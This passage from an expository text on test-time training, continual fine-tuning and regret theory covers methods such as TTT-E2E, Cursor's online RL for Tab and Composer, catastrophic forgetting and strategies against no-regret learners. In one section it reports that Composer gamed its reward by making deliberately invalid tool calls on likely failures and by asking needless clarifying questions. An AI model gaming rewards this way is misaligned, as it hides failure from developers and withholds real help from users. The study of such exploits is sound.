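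Trained layers often violate these conditions. They usually compute the step size from the current token, and many multiply the old matrix by a forgetting factor at every step. With a factor of 0.99, a pair stored 500 tokens ago has less than 1% of its original weight, so the layer can't match the best matrix for a long text. The bound also fails for a TTT layer that contains a neural network, because the loss isn't convex.

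Even a perfect regret guarantee would cover only how well the layer recalls values, and the layer's frozen weights determine those values. If the weights made every value zero, a matrix of zeros would have no recall error and no regret, but the layer would contribute nothing to the answer. Training prevents this by adjusting the frozen weights to improve the network's predictions, but only for texts like those in the training data.

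Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, measured how much the choice of loss matters. They took a network whose layers trained on recall error and made it train on next-token error instead. Its average loss on text fell from 2.819 to 2.806, a modest gain but well above the 0.001 they treat as noise.

### Training on the next token

The full method, TTT-E2E, comes closer to regret minimization on a useful loss. While reading a text, the model predicts each token, compares its predictions with the actual tokens and updates some of its weights by gradient descent. It always predicts a token before training on it, so the first sum in the regret formula is the deployed model's own prediction loss, and there is no need to convert training loss to deployment loss separately.

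The starting weights also matter. An older method, dynamic evaluation, starts from weights trained for use without updates. Tandon and colleagues instead meta-train the starting weights. They run the updates on each training text, average the losses along the way, and adjust the starting weights to lower that average. In a small test using a model with no attention to earlier tokens, dynamic evaluation helped only slightly, but with meta-trained starting weights the model nearly matched one with full attention.

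The main version attends to the last 8,192 tokens and makes one update per 1,024 tokens. It changes only the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, it had a lower average loss than a transformer that attends to the whole text and was 2.7 times as fast. In a smaller model, nearly all of the gain came from the updates, which lowered the loss from 2.825 to 2.805. However, most of the advantage over full attention came from early tokens, and little remained near the end of the text.

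No theorem bounds this regret, because the loss isn't convex in the feed-forward weights. A model with low average loss can also fail in a way that matters to a user. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E only 6%, about the same as a model with the same limited attention and no updates. If a passkey is ten tokens long, it contributes only ten of the 128,000 terms in the average loss, so training only weakly favors preserving it.

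In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) add test-time updates to existing models by letting one matrix in selected feed-forward blocks change after each chunk of text. Computing the full next-token gradient would take a lot of computation, so they give each block a local target that includes information about the next token. They prove that if a word appears a second time, the update raises the score of the word that followed it the first time and barely changes other scores. The proof assumes that different words have nearly unrelated internal representations and that a repeated word produces similar activity each time.

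Their update adds $\eta v_tz_t^\top$ to the matrix, where $z_t$ is the block's internal activity and $v_t$ is the target. Like linear attention, it doesn't subtract the matrix's current output from the target, so repeating the same pair of $z_t$ and $v_t$ pushes the output past the target.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) corrects this when the model is in use. Its method, TTT-NTP, uses the model's own internal state at the next position as the target. After reading the prompt, it fits all the targets together by ridge regression, changes the matrix once, writes the answer and restores the original matrix. This raised four models' scores on a long-context benchmark by 2.9 to 4.1 points. Feng and colleagues' method did not improve on the released models in the same comparison, although their paper had reported gains on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

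TTT-NTP stops learning before it generates the first word of its answer. If a user then points out a mistake, the correction can affect the next answer only through a new prompt, and by then the weights have been reset to their original values.

### Updates for a single problem

Other methods create extra practice for one query. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, applied this to agents that choose which software tool to call. For each query, their method has these steps:

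1. Compare the scores of the two most likely actions. If the gap is large, answer without training.
2. Otherwise, have the model write a practice example similar to the query.
3. Train a small set of added weights on the example and answer the query.
4. Restore the original weights.

Accuracy rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average across four benchmarks. But the process uses no outside loss and retains nothing after step 4. If the same query arrives 10,000 times, the system repeats the same steps with the same distribution of answers each time, even if every answer is wrong. The linear lower bound for memoryless policies still applies to the system as a whole.

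TTT-Discover, the method of *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), does receive outside feedback, because a program scores each proposed solution. It targets problems for which one excellent solution is worth more than many decent ones, such as finding a faster piece of code. The model makes many attempts at one problem, updates its weights after each group, and often builds on earlier attempts that scored well. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the objective for one starting point as

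$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the score of an attempt. For small $\beta$ this is close to the average score, and for large $\beta$ it approaches the highest possible score.

Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. With $\beta=1$, the objective is 0.5 for the steady policy and 0.16 for the risky one. Raising $\beta$ to 10 leaves the steady policy at 0.5 but lifts the risky one to 0.77, so training favours the risky policy even though its average score is only 0.1. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ for each group of attempts so that their weights are about as concentrated as equal weights on half the group would be.

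Low regret is the wrong standard for TTT-Discover. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that the method makes 25,600 attempts and returns the best one. If one attempt scored 0.9 and the other 25,599 scored 0.2, the total regret compared with scoring 0.9 every time would be about 17,900, but a researcher who needed only one solution would be satisfied.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* reports that on coding tasks with detailed scores, a simpler kind of test-time training worked best after one or two updates and then got worse. It suggests that longer training may still help on problems where few attempts earn any reward.

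The right method can also depend on the query. In Lu and Kankanhalli's *Agentic-TTT* (2026), training on each query with a method called SEAL raised accuracy on questions about a passage from 4% to 47%, but lowered it in mathematics from 53% to 16%. Lu and Kankanhalli trained a policy to choose among methods, which raised overall accuracy from 26% to 51% on queries selected so that most would benefit from some kind of training. Their system keeps the base model frozen and saves each set of added weights in a library for later queries.

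### Training on generated text

A model that writes a long answer can train on its own words as well as on text from outside. TTT-E2E does this whenever its output fills a batch. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (October 2026), Luo, Li and Ghanem tested this over streams of 128,000 tokens. Each stream began with about 8,000 tokens of a real book, and the model then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens. At intervals, they measured the model's loss on other passages written by people, then restored its earlier state so that the test would not affect the stream.

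They compared three designs:

- **Closed Loop:** the model writes a chunk, trains on it, keeps the update and uses the new weights to write the next chunk.
- **Writes Off:** the model writes and reads the chunks but discards each update.
- **Fixed Generation:** a frozen copy writes all the chunks, while a separate copy trains on them and keeps its updates.

The table shows how much more the loss on human text rose than it did with Writes Off. Losses are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. A rise of 3 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about a twentieth of its previous probability.

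| Model | Closed Loop | Fixed Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 3.01 | 0.05 |
| 760 million weights | 6.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.40 | not tested |

The damage was small at first and built up over many updates. In the smallest model, the Closed Loop text ended up almost entirely repetitive. Removing the effect of the updates on future training text prevented over 98% of the damage in both models. Neither synthetic text alone nor large weight changes can explain the damage, because Fixed Generation also used synthetic text and moved the weights further than the Closed Loop did.

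Luo and colleagues also gave some of the degraded text to other copies of the smallest model. Having the text in context alone raised the loss on human text by 1.6 nats, and training on it added another 2.3.

The failure also occurs outside TTT-E2E. Qwen3-4B, updated with ordinary Adam at the higher of two learning rates, worsened by 1.2 nats when it trained on its own text but improved by 0.17 nats when it trained on real text. The study found no clear damage at the lower rate.

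Real text helped most when it came at short, regular intervals. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real ones left about 6% of the damage when the real chunks were evenly spaced and 60% when they were grouped into bursts. Resetting the weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage but also more than half of the benefit of training on real text.

A more selective remedy, Settlement, keeps an update only if it doesn't raise the loss on a separate passage of real text. It removed nearly all the damage by accepting only 22 of 936 updates in the smallest model. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113. When the researchers used task reward as the test in a simulated web shop, agents completed 18.5% of tasks exactly, compared with 16.0% without updates and 10.5% when every update was kept.

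### When the learner writes its own losses

For convex losses, the gradient descent bound still holds in a closed loop. But different weights would have produced different text, and therefore different losses. As in the games against tit-for-tat, ordinary regret doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if a fixed alternative would have faced the same losses.

The bound can then mean very little, as the guessing game from the first section shows. Suppose the number in each round is always whatever the learner guessed. Every guess has zero loss, so the learner's regret can never be positive, even if it always guesses 0.9 and the numbers outside the game average 0.62. Similarly, a language model that has collapsed into repeating one phrase predicts its own text almost perfectly.

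Policy regret, which evaluates each alternative on the text it would have generated, is not enough here. If the loss is still computed on generated text, the best alternative is a model that repeats one word forever, because its text is completely predictable. The loss also has to come from something the learner does not control. Fixed Generation makes the training text independent of the learner's updates, and Settlement checks each update against text from outside the loop.

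### Tests of lasting memory

Better predictions within one text are also weak evidence that a model has learned something it can use later. In *Beyond Perplexity* (July 2026), Song, Chen and colleagues argue that people often treat lower loss as evidence of memory or personalization without testing for either. Neighbouring passages share a topic, names and style, so training on one passage can improve predictions of the next without storing any fact the model could retrieve in another conversation.

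They propose checking behaviour after removing the original text from the context. For a claim about remembered facts, the checks would include:

- **Recall:** the model answers a direct question about the fact.
- **Paraphrase:** it still answers when the question uses different words.
- **Delay:** it still answers after other material has intervened.
- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
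- **Conflict:** it gives the new answer after someone corrects the fact.

Song and colleagues also recommend comparing the update with storing the same information outside the weights and retrieving it when needed. A claim about preferences should be tested by checking whether the model's later choices change, and a claim about a procedure by checking whether the model can carry out a later task.

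To show why this matters, they gave three Qwen3 models single sentences containing invented access codes and made one small update on each sentence. The loss on the correct answer fell by 0.50 to 0.67 nats. Yet when they removed the sentence and asked for the code, every model failed all 48 questions. A fall of 0.5 nats multiplies a token's probability by about 1.65. If the correct token rises from 1% to 1.65%, a model that always chooses the most likely token will still choose another one.

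Stronger updates did produce recall. The smallest model then answered 73% of direct questions and 54% of paraphrased ones, but its score on the locality test fell from 98% to 10%. A simple search of stored notes found the code in all 48 cases, though it failed when the researchers added misleading notes. These experiments tested one basic update method, so a better method might pass, but they show that loss can fall sharply without producing any usable memory.

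### Where the second claim holds

Test-time training can guarantee low regret on recall error for a linear fast-weight layer in a trained policy, given suitable step sizes and bounded inputs. The guarantee holds until the layer's memory resets or starts to forget. In experiments on text the model didn't generate, TTT-E2E's updates lower next-token loss for the duration of the text, but no one has proved that its regret stays low.

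Neither result covers losses from actions. Suppose a model chooses between two levers by writing "left" or "right", and then trains on the conversation, including its own words. If it wrote "left", next-token training makes it more likely to write "left" again, whether or not the lever gave a reward. REINFORCE avoids this by multiplying each update by the reward. A model trained on the transcript could also learn that "left" is usually followed by a loss, but it would still need a rule for using that prediction to choose "right".

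To minimize regret on the levers, the system must receive their losses, use those losses in a no-regret rule for choosing actions, and keep the results for as long as it faces the choice.

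## Continual fine-tuning of deployed models

In continual fine-tuning, the developer repeatedly updates a deployed model's weights on data from its use. These changes persist, whereas test-time training usually discards its weight changes after one text or answer. A mistake with one user can therefore change the responses every user gets the next day. At least one company already updates commercial products this way several times a day.

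### From a suggestion to a new release

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of two such update loops, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked the results.

The first product, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

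$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and any later suggestions it leads to.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The gradient estimate is correct only if the suggestions came from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new weights to collect fresh data. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

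The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79\times1.28$ is about 1.01. In that case, the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

The second product, Composer, is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its loop:

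1. Serve the current version and collect billions of tokens of interactions with users.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update all the weights.
4. Test the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering.
5. Release the new version if it has not become significantly worse.

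One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

### Rewards that Composer exploited

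Composer, which calls tools to read files or run commands, also learned to collect reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

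Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it never wrote. Clarifying questions are sometimes appropriate, but this reward always favoured asking more, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploits are more likely in deployment than in simulation, but also easier to catch, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. Their reasoning is plausible for broken tool calls, but less convincing for behaviour that users like and that harms them later, such as code that runs well but contains a security flaw. Users would accept such code, so their feedback would reinforce it.

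### Where the learner ends

Between releases, a user of Tab or Composer interacts with a frozen model, whose responses change only with the code and other context. Any low regret the updates produce is therefore a property of the sequence of releases.

The learner that produces this sequence includes the network, the software that records feedback, the reward formula, the optimizer, the tests before release and the people who maintain them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, define a learning rule as a map from histories to a distribution over policies, which is broad enough to cover all of this. Under that definition, even a developer who retrains a model by hand whenever it gets worse follows a learning rule.

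A system may also store some of what it learns outside its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents as using interactions and feedback to update the weights, the persistent state of the harness, or both. The harness is the software around a model, including its stored notes and instructions. An agent that writes "this user prefers short functions" in a file can learn between releases.

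The boundary matters because one component can undo another's guarantee. Suppose a popular code library changes its commands, but the benchmark used before release still tests the old ones. Any update that teaches the model the new commands lowers its benchmark score, so the developer rejects it. Users keep getting outdated code, and regret grows linearly with the number of requests, even though the optimizer would have adapted.

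### Checking the loop against a regret bound

A regret bound for the whole loop would need at least the four things in the table.

| Requirement | What Cursor has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Timely feedback | Immediate reactions to Tab, and reactions to most Composer edits within an hour | Any response to that feedback in the weights before the next release |
| A loss that keeps its meaning | Rewards based on what users do | A reward for Composer that did not need repair |
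| Estimates for actions not taken | Suggestions sampled from the current model | Data on suggestions that Tab has stopped making |
| A suitable comparator | Comparisons between versions of the model | The best model or sequence of models for the same users |

Online learning allows the loss function to change in every round, so Cursor's changes to the reward fit the protocol. But low regret on a reward that favored unnecessary questions would be weak evidence that Composer served its users well.

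Missing data is a harder problem. Showing nothing earns 0 under the simplified reward above, and a basic policy gradient update is multiplied by the reward, so it changes nothing. Suppose Tab almost never completes a certain kind of test because users had accepted only 10% of those suggestions. If new programming habits raise the rate to 60%, Tab has almost no data from which to learn this. Bandit algorithms avoid the problem by trying every action now and then and dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, which makes the estimates correct on average. In a deployed product, this means showing some users suggestions that the model predicts they will reject.

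The choice of comparator also determines who benefits from low regret. Suppose 90% of users want one coding style and 10% want another, and the model cannot tell them apart. The best fixed model always uses the majority's style. A fine-tuning loop that does the same has zero regret, but the other 10% of users always get the wrong style.

Even a loop that met all four requirements would not have the guarantee of online gradient descent, which requires convex losses.

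### When the best weights move

The best weights for a coding tool change along with libraries and users' habits, so dynamic regret is a more relevant measure than regret against one fixed model. For convex losses, a small change to the earlier proof for online gradient descent covers a comparator $u_t$ that moves. When it moves to $u_{t+1}$, its squared distance from the learner's weights can grow by at most $2D\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|$. Adding these increases to the original bound gives

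$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u_t)\big)\le\frac{D^2+2DP_T}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2},$$

where $P_T$ is the comparator's path length. With the best step size, the right side equals $G\sqrt{T(D^2+2DP_T)}$.

The table applies this to a year of releases with $D=G=1$. Each round is the period between two releases, its loss is the average over all requests in that period, and the comparator can move only between rounds.

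| Time between releases | Rounds per year | Bound per request, best weights fixed | Bound per request, path length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4,380 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| 5 hours | 1,752 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

Frequent releases help because the learner can follow the comparator in smaller steps. With monthly releases, the second bound is almost useless because the losses of any two settings differ by at most 1 anyway. However, the table uses the same limit on gradient length in every row, although gradients from two hours of data are noisier than those from a month. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer needs large batches to make progress.

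If the best weights keep moving at a steady speed, their path length (the total distance they move) grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the bound on average regret does not converge to zero.

### Predictable change

Path length increases with every move of the comparator, even a predictable one. *Prospective Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which two classification tasks alternate every 500 steps. In one version, the second task is the first with the labels swapped, so a classifier that is wrong 8% of the time on one task is wrong 92% of the time on the other. Every fixed classifier therefore has an average error of 50%, and low regret against the best fixed classifier means little.

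In the experiment, follow-the-leader learned the first task and failed on the second. Online gradient descent's error rose at every switch, then fell as it unlearned the previous task. Neither rule used the fact that the tasks switched every 500 steps. A learner that kept two classifiers and alternated between them on that schedule could get close to the 8% error in every period.

A developer can make the fixed comparator more demanding by giving the model the date or another sign of the coming change. The comparator is then the best fixed rule that can also use this information, and such a rule could switch classifiers every 500 steps. Finn and colleagues instead use a comparator that adapts to each task. They prove that regret against it grows only in proportion to $\log T$ over $T$ tasks if the losses are smooth and strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount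 everywhere. This condition again excludes deep networks.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a network on a new task can damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for language models. In one study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights, domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined during continual fine-tuning, and larger models declined more. Another study found that training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction following and the effects of safety training.

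Some of the measured loss may be recoverable. Hou and colleagues describe a study in which part of the decline was "spurious forgetting", where the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this. They also report that training on a model's own recent outputs, as Cursor does, tends to cause less forgetting than training on data from elsewhere.

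Regret does not always increase when a model forgets something, because it includes only losses on the requests the model receives. A model that forgets an old programming language incurs no loss if nobody uses that language again. But if very few users ask for help attacking a computer system, the feedback may never show that the model has stopped refusing such requests. A developer has to test for that separately before each release.

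Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and co-authors showed that it can affect standard deep learning methods on long sequences of tasks. The choice of optimizer may matter too, since Behdin and colleagues cite a finding that Adam, which continual learners often use, was unsuitable for adapting step sizes in a simple continual-learning problem. Cursor does not say in its posts whether Tab or Composer is becoming harder to train, which would be useful to know for a product that can have over a thousand releases a year.

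### Eight ways of updating

The best way to update a model seems to depend on how the world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. The model trains on a sequence of stages, and after each one the researchers test it on all the stages. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, backward transfer over $K$ stages is

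$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}\big).$$

A negative value means later training damaged earlier skills. The table shows results for three of the methods. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. SDFT fine-tunes the weights while keeping the outputs close to those of the previous version. GRPO, as before, rewards final answers.

| What changes between stages | Good result | Poor result |
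|---|---|---|
| The subject (tool use, then finance, then biology) | SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's accuracy on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it after biology |
| Some facts (monthly copies of Wikipedia) | GRPO learned changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| The meaning of weak signals (company filings used to predict share prices) | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to 62% | GRPO and GEPA got worse on later years |

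SDFT pulls the model towards its previous version, which helps when old knowledge remains useful but makes it a poor way to correct outdated facts. GRPO can replace facts, but it also reinforces wrong answers when the reward is mostly noise. In-Place Test-Time Training, which resets after every input, changed little in any of these settings.

Stored notes can still be useful. In a simulated Gmail where tasks required several connected actions, a growing list of written advice raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The benefit shrank on the longest tasks for both models tested.

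The researchers warn against reading the benchmark as a ranking, because almost all of it uses one fairly small model without extended reasoning. The benchmark also measures accuracy after each stage, so a method that learns quickly but forgets could have lower regret than its final scores suggest. Still, the results make it unlikely that one fixed update method suits every deployment.

### Constant updates or tested releases

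Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies when a trustworthy reward keeps arriving and no policy within the system's reach is optimal for everything it will meet. They list four reasons why a policy that was good at release may not stay good:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings.
- Conditions change for outside reasons, such as the season or wear on a machine.
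- People change what they want the system to do.
- Situations arise that training did not cover.

In their simulation of a pendulum with a slowly rusting joint, a frozen policy eventually failed while one that kept learning still worked. Their main commercial example besides Tab is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using a system that learned from each result. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft's researchers reported shorter waits and over $30 million in additional revenue a year.

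With fixed releases, a developer can test one policy thoroughly and know that users will get the policy that passed. Frequent updates make this harder. If outside experts take two weeks to examine a version of Composer, Cursor could have released about 67 newer versions by the time they finish. Automated tests can run on every version, but they cover only failures that somebody anticipated.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is also unsafe, because it gets worse as the world changes and people must then retrain it. They accept that learning should stop when the reward is absent or unreliable, and that a solved game such as checkers needs no further learning.

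The commercial evidence supports learning from users more strongly than it supports learning continuously. Neither Cursor nor Lyft reports a comparison with a model that was trained on the same feedback but tested for longer and released monthly. Behdin and colleagues also want the system itself to decide when and how to update, whereas at Cursor people repaired the reward each time Composer exploited it.

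Constant updates make sense for Tab, where a bad suggestion wastes a second and the user reacts immediately. They are harder to justify for a system that advises on medicines, because its worst mistakes may take months to appear and may never be reflected in the reward.

### Profiting from a learner

An opponent can exploit a frozen player by finding a weakness, as attackers did with KataGo. If the player instead keeps learning by a known rule, an opponent can exploit it by planning what experience to give it. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, study this for mean-based rules, which almost never pick an action whose total past reward is well below the best. Mean-based rules include Hedge, follow-the-perturbed-leader and common versions of EXP3, a relative of Hedge for bandit feedback.

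In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies. The value is 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The buyer runs a separate copy of Hedge for each value, and each copy learns whether to buy. Over 1,200 rounds, a fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 would bring the seller 300 in expectation, and no other fixed price does better.

Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. The table shows the results, leaving out the few rounds Hedge takes to switch.

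| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | Stops buying after round | Expected payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1,200 | 150 |
| Total | | | 400 |

The copy with a value of 1/4 gains 1/4 on each free item and then loses 3/4 on each purchase, so 200 rounds of high prices cancel its gains from 600 free rounds. The copy with a value of 1/2 loses its gains more slowly and keeps overpaying until the end. It finishes with a total gain of zero, the same as if it had never bought anything, so it has no regret. With more elaborate offers, the seller can collect almost the buyer's full value of 600. Policy regret would not detect the problem either, because the seller sets every price in advance and does not react to the buyer.

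A stronger form of regret does reveal it. If the copy with a value of 1/2 had stopped buying after round 800, as the copy with a value of 1/4 did, it would have kept an expected gain of 50. Braverman and colleagues construct a learning rule that also has no regret relative to the choices it would have made with a lower value. Against this rule, the seller can earn at most what the best fixed price would bring, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round.

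*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to general two-player games. It uses the Stackelberg value as a benchmark, which is the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Under mild assumptions, a player who knows that the opponent is a no-regret learner can earn roughly this much per round. The player cannot earn more if the learner has only two actions or the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

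With three actions, the player can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg value. In one game where that value is zero, the player uses one action for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half, and earns about 1 per round. A mean-based learner spends most of the second half on an action that gives it 0, although another would have given it 1. That other action had lost 1 per round in the first half, so its total never moves clearly ahead. The learner's ordinary regret therefore stays near zero, but its swap regret is about half the number of rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the player can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run.

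An opponent can still lead a learner that has low swap regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which an opponent needs exponentially many rounds to learn the Stackelberg strategy against one mean-based rule, but far fewer against a learner with no swap regret. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the protection can also take a long time to work because the opponent's advantage may shrink very slowly as swap regret falls. The same work notes that games with private information, such as the auction above, and games with several moves in sequence need stronger conditions than low swap regret.
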